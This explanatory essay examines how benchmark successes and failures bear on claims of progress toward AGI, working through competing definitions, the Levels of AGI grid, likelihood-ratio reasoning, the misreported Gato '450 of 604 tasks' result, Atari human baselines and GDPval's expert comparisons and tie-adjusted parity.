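# Evaluating claims of progress toward AGI: what counts of tasks won or failed can show

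## The claims, and what general capability means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one job. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 article on military technology. The AI researcher Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Several companies now name AGI as their goal, so people ask how near it is. They have to infer the answer from tests, usually in one of two ways.

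The inference from success is that a system is at or near AGI because it matches experts on most of the tasks tested. The inference from failure is that a system is not at or near AGI because it cannot do a particular task. Both go from results on particular tasks to a conclusion about general capability, which is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including ones that were not in the system's training or testing.

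A prominent example of the inference from success came in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra along with a long list of test scores. "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, as Forlini (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He also said "I do leave it up to the reader" to decide, before adding "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without that qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, and promised "400K GPUs coming online next", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

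Huang had sold OpenAI the chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in the company in February. These financial ties are a good reason to check his claim, but they don't make it false. Checking it is hard because he didn't define AGI. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found that the September post did not include this definition.

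Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Even if he is right, whether those failures show that Astra falls short of AGI depends on what AGI requires and why Astra fails.

### Tasks, benchmarks and baselines

In this literature, a task is a single piece of work with some way of judging the result, such as answering a question, drafting a contract or finishing a level of a game. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so every system is tested in the same way. Researchers like benchmarks because they are cheap to rerun and easy to reproduce. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits them with much of the field's progress but also says that people who optimise for one score take shortcuts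 on everything the score leaves out. For example, the winning models on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

A baseline is the performance one compares a system's score with, such as that of a person, a random guesser or last year's model. A score of 70 per cent means little without one. A human baseline also depends on which people are chosen. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while others compare a system only with adults who already have the skill in question. A model that translates Portuguese better than the average adult may still be worse than nearly everyone who speaks Portuguese, yet a press release could call it "human-level".

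A held-out task is one that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. If the training data included the answers, or close copies of them, a system's score mostly reflects that exposure. For this reason *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, counts the benchmark as beaten only when a system matches human efficiency on private games it has not encountered before.

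### Three families of definition

Most definitions of AGI now in use fall into three families, which differ in what they count as an achievement.

The best-known economic definition, in OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a high bar, since the system must outperform people largely unaided, but it leaves unclear whether "most" means most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that "economically valuable" is itself a value judgement, since it depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a broader definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is much harder to turn into a test.

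Other researchers start from psychology and ask whether a system matches the profile of human mental abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They divide that versatility into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They exclude physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, have a similar scheme with their own ten faculties.

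A third approach treats intelligence as the ability to learn. Chollet argues that what matters is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at any given task is a poor measure, in his view, because a developer with enough training data can "buy" as much of it as the budget allows. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark series that grew out of his paper, reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn "any skill a human can" at least as efficiently as a person.

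### The Levels of AGI grid

All of these definitions set a threshold for AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a grid instead. Its rows record how well a system performs, mostly as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the 2023 paper.

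| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
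| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

A system's general rating depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so excelling in a few areas does not raise it. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks. Physical ability makes a system more general, but no level requires it.

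The grid helps locate disagreements. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI most closely matches many older definitions, while the definition in OpenAI's charter belongs at Exceptional. Two people could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one of them sets the threshold two levels higher.

The grid's columns are its weaker part. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of it instead. The criticism is fair, because a system that is expert at half of all office work and hopeless at the rest doesn't fit naturally in either column. Morris and colleagues also decline to set the share of tasks that a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably short of 100%, since people's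 abilities are uneven too.

### One result, several verdicts

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a judgment about AGI depends on the definition used. The model reached 99.9% with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with another. If intelligence means efficient learning, this is very direct evidence of it, because the games were new to the model and, with the more helpful software, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Even so, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules.

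The same result hardly matters under the definition in OpenAI's charter, since nobody earns a living by playing these games. Tests of paid work are more relevant. On a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below its predecessor's position, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This does not refute Brockman, because a model can fall in rank and still do the work well. But the most striking number from the launch bore on a different definition from the one in his company's charter. On Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, the games would bear mainly on reasoning about new problems, which is one of ten abilities.

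Conversely, a model that drafts commercial leases as well as a good solicitor, after training on a million leases, would be real progress towards the charter's threshold. But this skill would barely raise the model's score on a profile that excludes professional know-how, and Chollet would compare the million leases with the number a trainee solicitor needs to read.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied a more formal version of this exercise to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and was undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. A single author did all the scoring, using evidence from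 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but it is much harder to dispute that they differ between definitions.

Definitions also differ in how many failures they allow. The charter's "most" allows many. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the AGI label for a score of 100%, so one missing ability is enough to withhold it. In 2025 they gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories. ARC Prize's phrase "any skill a human can" is just as strict if taken literally. Morris and colleagues seem inconsistent. They write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. But if a pass mark below 100% is enough, a handful of such tasks cannot show that.

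A robot arm that cannot stack blocks falls outside both the ability profile and the grid. It counts under the charter only if "work" includes manual work. Because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, Morris and colleagues guess that the company did not mean to include manual work, but the closure is weak evidence for the meaning of a sentence written in 2018.

### How much a result is worth

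The choice of definition determines which results are relevant, but not how much they should change anyone's confidence in a claim. In probability theory, a result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the result by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the ratio is 1, even an impressive result leaves the odds unchanged.

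Chollet's discussion of chess illustrates this rule. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays at a high level must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. People who learn well are therefore far more likely to play strongly than people who don't, which makes strong play good evidence of general ability in a person. It is almost no evidence of general ability in a chess program, because the program's strength comes from its programmers and its computing power, and it can play superbly with no general ability at all.

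This example of a success uses invented numbers. An observer gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a system is a Competent AGI in Morris and colleagues' sense. The system then matches experts on a benchmark. A system that general would do so with probability 0.95. But the tasks are public, and the developer has trained hard on similar ones, so a much narrower system would also succeed with probability 0.60. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.40, which is a probability of 28%.

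Suppose instead that the tasks are held out and unlike anything in the training data, so that a narrower system would match the experts with probability only 0.10. The ratio is now 9.5, the odds become about 2.4, and the probability rises to 70%. The headline would be the same in both cases. The probability is 28% in one and 70% in the other because the cases differ in how easily a system without general ability could have produced the score, which can't be determined from the score alone.

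An observer who starts at 50% on the same hypothesis might see the system fail to stack blocks with a robot arm. Competent AGI covers only non-physical tasks, so a system that met the definition might still fail because of a clumsy gripper, a poor camera or a lack of practice with the arm. If the probability of failure is 0.80 for a system that meets the definition and 0.90 for one that does not, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.89, and the observer should move from 50% to 47%.

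The same failure is strong evidence against the hypothesis "this system, with this arm, can do most manual work", because a system that could do most manual work would almost never drop the blocks. If the chance of failure is 0.05 when this hypothesis is true and still 0.90 when it is false, the ratio falls to about 0.06, and an observer who began at 50% ends near 5%.

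## Reading a claim back to its source: Gato and the 604 tasks

All of these calculations require knowing what the result was, and a headline is often a bad guide to that. In May 2022 DeepMind, the AI company Google acquired in 2014, presented a system called Gato. Three weeks later Malay Mail (2022) reported that Gato "could out-perform human experts" in 450 of its 604 tasks. DeepMind had reported a much weaker result, and the difference matters because a system that outperformed experts on that many tasks would have had a serious claim to general capability. Readers can find the weaker result by checking in DeepMind's paper who the expert was, what score Gato needed and which tasks made up the 604.

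### One network, trained to imitate

Gato is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models such as GPT-3. A language model learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, stored as a number. DeepMind's researchers extended this method beyond text. They cut images into small square patches and converted joint angles, button presses and motor commands into numbers. A stretch of play in any game or simulator then became one long sequence of what the player saw and did, in order. They trained a single network to predict the actions in these sequences, along with the words in ordinary text and picture captions.

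Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could run fast enough to control a real robot arm.

When Gato plays, it receives an observation and predicts an action one token at a time. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. Gato can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, according to *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind's post announcing the system. In the tests, the researchers first showed it part of a successful run at the same task, so it did not have to work out what to do from the screen alone.

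Many earlier game-playing systems learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that bring a higher score. Gato instead learned only to predict what the recorded player did next, so one would expect it to approach the recorded players' scores but seldom exceed them.

Gato was new in how much a single network could do. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, learned Go, chess and shogi but had to forget one game before it could learn the next. Melissa Heikkilä (2022) made this comparison in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool* and called Gato "a small advance but a significant one". This range came with lower quality. The Decoder's *Is Gato a precursor for general artificial intelligence?* pointed out that Gato did a bit of everything but nothing better than other AI systems.

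### Half of an expert's score

The result takes up one sentence of DeepMind's paper: Gato performs "over 450 out of 604 tasks at over a 50% expert score threshold". The percentage is an expert-normalised score, which places Gato's average result on a task between random play, at 0%, and the expert, at 100%:

normalised score = 100% × (Gato's average − random average) ÷ (expert's score − random average)

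Suppose random button-pressing earns 10 points in some game, the expert earns 110 and Gato averages 65. Gato's normalised score is (65 − 10) ÷ (110 − 10), or 55%, so the game counts towards the 450 even if Gato never beat the expert at it.

For most tasks, the expert was a specialist program trained by reinforcement learning rather than a person, and Gato was trained on recordings of that same program performing the task. The threshold therefore measures how much of that program's skill Gato learned.

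Some of the teachers were unusual experts. In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which the player follows written instructions, the teacher was a hand-written program with access to information that an ordinary player lacks. In DM Lab, a collection of 3D mazes, the researchers trained one agent on 18 levels and then ran it on all 255 "without further training", according to a passage of the paper quoted in the LessWrong post *A Generalist Agent*. The "expert" had therefore not trained on most of the DM Lab levels. Half of its score could be a good result on one level and a poor one on another, but the normalised score would be the same.

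Gato had trained on all of these tasks, so a competent imitator that couldn't learn anything new could also reach half its teachers' scores. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the count barely raises the odds that Gato has general capability. The count is much better evidence for the narrower claim that one fairly small network can hold hundreds of skills and keep a good part of each.

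The count also depends on the choice of a 50% threshold. On Meta-World, a set of 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm, Gato passed 50% of the expert's score on 44 tasks, 80% on 35 and 90% on only 3. DeepMind's paper includes a chart of how many tasks Gato passed at each threshold, so readers can pick a stricter one.

A later comparison shows how much can depend on the choice of threshold. *Is Imitation All You Need?* (2023) introduced an agent called DualMind and used Gato's threshold count to compare the two. DualMind passed the 90% threshold on more than 27 Meta-World tasks, against Gato's three, but at 80% and 50% the two agents were roughly level. A reader who saw only the 90% count would think DualMind nine times as good. DualMind's developers also warned that a fully fair comparison would require access to Gato, which they did not have.

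### Where the 604 comes from

DeepMind's inventory of Gato's training data lists 596 control tasks, meaning tasks in which the system acts in some environment.

| Source of the tasks | What the player does | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DM Lab | explores 3D mazes from a first-person view | 254 |
| DM Control Suite, four versions | moves simulated bodies, such as a walking figure or a pole on a cart | 110 |
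| Atari, two sets (51 and 28) | plays 1980s-style console games | 79 |
| BabyAI | follows written instructions in a grid world | 46 |
| Meta-World | handles objects with a simulated robot arm | 45 |
| Modular RL | makes simulated creatures with different limbs walk | 38 |
| Procgen | plays games whose levels a program generates | 16 |
| Five smaller sources | pushes boxes in puzzles, stacks blocks, handles objects | 8 |
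| Total | | 596 |

DM Lab alone supplies 43% of the tasks. The 110 from the DM Control Suite come from about 30 basic tasks in four versions. One version gives the agent exact positions and speeds, another gives it camera images, and the other two randomly vary the physical properties of the bodies. Because so many of the tasks are closely related, the list amounts to far fewer than 596 independent tests.

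Gato also trained on eight datasets of text and images, including web pages, captioned pictures and questions about photographs. Adding 8 to 596 gives 604, which is evidently how DeepMind reached its total. These eight datasets have no expert score, so Gato could not have passed the threshold on any of them. The 450 therefore come from at most 596 tasks. (The chart behind the count covers only simulated tasks, which also rules out the one that used a real robot arm.)

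This correction only raises the percentage from 74.5% to 75.5%, but it also means that none of the 450 tasks were conversation or picture captioning. Both featured prominently in the news coverage and made Gato sound much more like a person than its maze-running did. Instead of including them in the count, DeepMind published samples of mixed quality. In one sample Gato correctly named Paris as the capital of France, while in a longer conversation it answered Marseille.

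Gato's scores also varied greatly between groups of tasks. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which introduced a similar agent called JAT, lists Gato's average normalised scores as 93.2% on BabyAI, 87.0% on Meta-World, 63.6% on the DM Control Suite and 30.9% on Atari. Gato was close to expert level in BabyAI's grid worlds, but in the Atari games, the tasks most readers would recognise, it was on average less than a third of the way from random play to expert level.

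### People, and tasks Gato had not seen

DeepMind also used Atari to compare Gato with people. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 games, and at least doubled it in 11 of those, as *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* correctly reported. It did worse than the average human in the other 28. This is a respectable result for a system that learned only by imitation, and the closest the paper comes to showing that Gato outperforms people. But it doesn't support the headlines, which were about experts and 450 tasks.

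Gato averaged only 30.9% of the expert's score but beat the average human in 23 games, because the specialist programs are far better than people at some Atari games. JAT likewise averaged 14.1% of the expert's score across 57 Atari games but beat the average human in 21 of them. In other games the specialists are weak. DeepMind found that its own experts scored below the average human on 7 of the 51 games. Half the expert's score can therefore be well above human performance in one game and well below it in another.

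DeepMind also trained a network of about the same size on Atari alone. That network beat the average human in 44 games, every game in which the recorded experts had done so. The gap between 44 and Gato's 23 roughly measures how much Gato's breadth reduced its performance on Atari.

The paper's most relevant evidence on general capability comes from a smaller experiment on four tasks held out of the network's training: swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly task for the simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a DM Lab maze, and Atari boxing. The researchers would have preferred to show the network a few demonstrations of each new task and let it play, but demonstrations are long, and too few fit in the network's context to be useful. They instead fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on recordings of the new task.

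To test whether the earlier training helped, *A Generalist Agent* compares four networks fine-tuned on each held-out task. One had already trained on everything except the held-out tasks, another only on tasks from the same source, and a third only on text and images. The fourth had no earlier training.

On the pole and assembly tasks, the network that had trained on everything did best, which is evidence of transfer, meaning that practice on other tasks helped with the new one. In the DM Lab maze, training on other DM Lab levels was enough to bring the score close to the maximum, and adding everything else didn't visibly help. On boxing, the network that started from scratch did best. The researchers suggested that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. That may be right, but the data included dozens of other Atari games, and a person who had played that many would expect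 to learn another one faster.

With four tasks and such mixed results, the experiment supports only the conclusion that Gato's training gave it a head start on some new tasks, though it still had to train on each one. DeepMind's next robot agent worked in much the same way. According to *RoboCat* (2023), the company trained it by Gato's procedure on 240 tasks and then fine-tuned it on 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each real-world task.

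### How half a score became a win

Several outlets misreported the threshold as a win over human experts. ActuIA's *Focus on Gato* attributed to DeepMind the claim that Gato "would be better than human experts in 450 of the 604 tasks". RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We've Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* said Gato beat an expert half of the time and gave the number of tasks as 405 instead of 450. *Google would have created the first generalized artificial intelligence* (2022), a translated article circulated by rael-science, said Gato beat human experts half the time on 450 tasks. A Malay Mail article said near the top that Gato could outperform human experts in 450 tasks, and further down that it outperformed an expert "in more than half of cases" on those tasks.

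The "half the time" version mistakes a relative score for a win rate. A pupil who gets half as many marks as the teacher on every test has not beaten the teacher on half of the tests. Measuring how often Gato beats an expert would require pairing its attempts with the expert's and counting the wins, but DeepMind based its count on average scores. Once the 50% has become "half the time", it is easy to drop the qualifier and claim that Gato is better than experts. Calling the experts "human" is a separate mistake. Most readers take an expert to be a person, and a journalist who did not look up where the training data came from would have had little reason to suspect otherwise.

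DeepMind's phrase "at over a 50% expert score threshold" is clumsy, and a hurried reader could misunderstand it, but the correct meaning was not hard to find. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* reported that Gato achieved at least 50 percent of the recorded score on more than 450 tasks, and The Decoder described this level as about half of an expert's performance. DeepMind's announcement also described its chart as showing tasks above a percentage of the expert's score.

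### "The Game is Over"

The argument about Gato and AGI began almost at once. On 13 May the journalist Tristan Greene wrote in The Next Web (2022) that DeepMind had built an "illusionist" with more than 600 tricks. He likened Gato to a console that stores 600 games rather than a single game with 600 ways to play it. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's developers, answered on Twitter the next day: "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Independent ran a headline that DeepMind "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI".

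This headline also needs checking against its source, a thread in which de Freitas gave his own opinion and did not speak for the company. In the text of the thread, as The Next Web reprinted it, he did not mention Gato by name or say when AGI would arrive. He wrote that research was still needed on problems including efficiency, memory and new kinds of data. The article with that headline, *‘The Game is Over’* (Cuthbertson, 2022), reported that he answered "Far still" when asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. He also said safety was probably the biggest challenge. Even Greene, writing in Undark a month later, accepted that de Freitas expected to need new algorithms and architectures.

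De Freitas claimed that researchers already knew how to work on the remaining obstacles to AGI. Gato gave this bold forecast only limited support. DeepMind compared three sizes of the network, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training data. This suggests that a bigger Gato would be a better imitator. Whether it would also cope with unfamiliar tasks is a separate question, and the main evidence on it came from the four held-out tasks.

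Some of de Freitas's colleagues at DeepMind were more cautious. Murray Shanahan saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation. Heikkilä asked two other Gato developers, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, whether the system was heading towards AGI. Neither would make a prediction, and Kay compared the question to predicting the stock market.

In the best-known reply, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded that de Freitas knew that "you can't just make the models bigger and hope for success". But he complained that systems like Gato combined impressive feats with mistakes that would send a parent to a neurologist if a child made them routinely. He wrote that researchers had described such failures in 1988 and that the failures had not gone away. He also argued that a strategy that solves a few problems will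 not necessarily solve all problems.

Marcus's last point is correct, and it applies to the 450 tasks. His argument from mistakes is weaker, because it depends on better models continuing to make them. One of his main examples was that the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue one, and image generators can now do that.

Marcus wrote in *What game over for the latest paradigm* that de Freitas never answered the criticisms. More than three years after the original exchange, he declared himself vindicated in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*. GPT-6 Astra's 2026 scores on puzzle games that were new to it make this verdict harder to accept. They do not clearly vindicate de Freitas either, because his list of scaling problems was so broad that almost any improvement could count as scale.

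The most useful comment on Gato itself came from Jacob Andreas of MIT. He told Heikkilä that Gato was a "generalist" because it could do many different things, but that a "general" AI would be able to adapt to new tasks unlike those it had trained on, and the field was still far from that. Greene's console comparison makes a similar point but overstates it. He called Gato a bundle of narrow models, but it is a single network. Also, having 600 games does not help a console run the next one, whereas Gato's training did help it learn to swing up a pole.

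Gato is a single network that learned to imitate experts, most of them not human. On more than 450 of the 596 control tasks in its training data, it averaged at least half the expert's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero, after being given a demonstration of the task.

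## Checking who the expert was and what counts as beating one

Most of Gato's experts were programs. Human experts would have made the comparison easier to understand, but people differ so much in almost any skill that "human level" can mean very different things. Whoever runs a comparison has to decide which people to recruit and how many, what to pay them, how much time to give them, which tools to allow and how much practice they get first. They also have to decide whether the system must beat the average score, the median score, the best score in the group, or a record that somebody set after years of trying.

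*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the people AI is compared with are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators. It also summarises a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found small samples, different questions for people and models, and results reported with no indication of uncertainty. If a model beats five of the developer's colleagues by two points, we can't tell from that result whether it would beat five other people.

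Test conditions can favour either the people or the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets no examples at all. Burnell and colleagues would give both sides the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. That is a sensible rule, but even an identical time limit can favour one side. In the programming contests of *ALE-Bench* (2025), AI models typically did better in short contests than in long ones. The models can write and test many solutions in the time a person needs to explore a few.

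A ranking among people can mislead too. On *ALE-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants. People with similar ratings reached a performance score of 1,600 on 56.2% of problems, but the model did so on only 32.5%, about as often as people rated several hundred points lower. It reached 2,400 on 5.0% of problems, slightly more than their 4.0%. An employer who needed dependable work would therefore have been wrong to treat the model as equal to people with similar ratings.

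Publishing the whole ranking at least lets readers choose which human teams to compare a system with. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranked several AI systems alongside 29 human teams from a data-science competition. All of the systems finished well below the best participants in every field, but a developer could have called one of them "human-level" by comparing it with a team ranked low enough.

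*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, contains a checklist that works for most comparisons between models and people. Testers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Testers without a human baseline should explain why and offer some other reference point. A report could satisfy every item and still have a poor baseline, but readers could see that it was poor.

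### Atari: the ordinary player and the record holder

The old Atari console games show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of bar. Researchers usually score a game-playing agent on a scale like Gato's, with random play at 0%, but with a human tester's average score at 100%. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind presented the first reinforcement-learning agent to score above 100% on all 57 games in the standard set.

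A year earlier, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) had put the human world records for 58 games on that scale. The median record was about 4,400%, meaning that in a typical game the record holder had scored about 44 times as far above random play as the tester whose average defined "human".

They then set the human record as 100% instead. Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of the time, had a median score of about 200% on the usual scale and 4.2% on the new one. Whether it looked far better or far worse than a human therefore depended on which human it was compared with.

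The time limit also affected how many records an agent beat. Most researchers stopped each game after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. Toromanoff and colleagues' improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, beat no records with a five-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and four with no limit.

Agent57 did much better, but it was still far from beating the best people in every game. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists its score in Alien as about 298,000 points, against a record of 252,000. In Asteroids it scored about 151,000 against a record of 10.5 million, which is 1.4% of the way from random play to the record. It beat the record in three of the first ten games in alphabetical order. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, counted at least 35 records that the leading agents had not yet broken.

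Fan also objected to the amount of practice. Agent57 trained for the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than Atari games had existed. The amount needed soon fell. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent that passed the same human baseline on all 57 games after 390 million frames, while Agent57 had needed 78 billion. By Fan's conversion, that is about 75 days of play instead of 41 years.

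Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had conceded that the usual baseline might underestimate people, but they defended it as a mark of "reasonable performance". This is a good defence if the aim is to judge generality. Earlier agents had passed the baseline on 51 or 52 games, some by enormous margins, but often learned almost nothing in the rest. Requiring an agent to pass a modest bar in every game exposes these failures, which a high average score would hide.

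World records are a poor test of generality, because different people set them and no one comes close to holding them all. A person with ordinary human breadth would fall short of the record in nearly every game. A record is also the best attempt ever made, while an agent's score is usually an average. But records are the right comparison for claims of "superhuman" play, and Toromanoff and colleagues were right to object when researchers called agents superhuman for beating a fairly ordinary player.

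### GDPval: blind comparisons with professionals

More people care whether a machine can do their job than whether it can beat them at Asteroids. The best-known test of whether it can do their job is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a serious attempt at an expert comparison and much more demanding than Gato's.

The team started from 831 occupations in US government wage data and chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the "predominantly digital" occupations that earn the most in total wages. They used GPT-4o to classify the tasks that a US Department of Labor database lists for each occupation. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work, weighted by each task's frequency, importance and relevance. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.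 The list includes lawyers, nurses, software developers and concierges but not cooks or bricklayers.

The team then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten got through. The bar is therefore probably higher than the one Morris and colleagues set for their Competent level, which is the performance of the median skilled adult.

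These professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the results come from this public set of 220.

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request and ranked the unlabeled products, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The blinding was imperfect because style could reveal which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

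To measure how much graders agreed, the team scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged over many comparisons. Agreement averaged 71% between human graders, and 66% between human graders and an automatic grader that OpenAI built to save money.

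Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because a grader who called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. A tie is never more than half a point from any other verdict. Experienced professionals evidently disagreed quite often about which of two documents was better.

Random disagreement mostly averages out over 1,980 comparisons, but a shared preference does not. If most graders are too easily impressed by handsome slides, hiring more of them only measures that weakness more precisely. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* raised a related worry, that graders may differ in how they weigh accuracy, looks and usability. The 2025 results give some reason to take this seriously. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which stood out for layout and formatting, finished ahead of GPT-5, which stood out for accuracy. (It also counts in OpenAI's favour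 that it published a test in which a rival came first.)

The automatic grader is also biased. It is a version of GPT-5, and it agreed less with human experts when it judged the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models favour their own answers, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for people.

### What parity means when there are ties

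The usual headline figure from GDPval is the wins-or-ties rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work at least as good as the expert's. Of the seven models tested in the original 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote that models matched or outperformed the experts in "just over half the tasks". That is hard to reconcile with a rate just under half, so the 47.6% figure is safer to quote.

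The rate then rose quickly. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The poster describes several models as being above "the 50% parity line". But 50% is not parity on this measure, unless there are no ties. Suppose graders prefer the model's work in a share w of comparisons, prefer the expert's in a share l, and call the remaining share t a tie. The three shares add up to 1:

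w + t + l = 1

If the model and the expert are equally good, each should win as often as the other, so w = l. Each share must then be (1 − t)/2, and the wins-or-ties rate at parity is

w + t = (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

If 20% of comparisons are ties, parity is a win-or-tie rate of 60%. A model with a rate of 55% would be above the poster's line, yet graders would prefer the expert's work in 45% of comparisons and the model's in only 35%.

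The table applies the formula to GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%. Its share of losses is 15.1% whatever the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Wins-or-ties rate at parity | GPT-5.5's wins | GPT-5.5's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| 10% | 55% | 74.9% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 64.9% | 15.1% |
| 40% | 70% | 44.9% | 15.1% |
| 70% | 85% | 14.9% | 15.1% |

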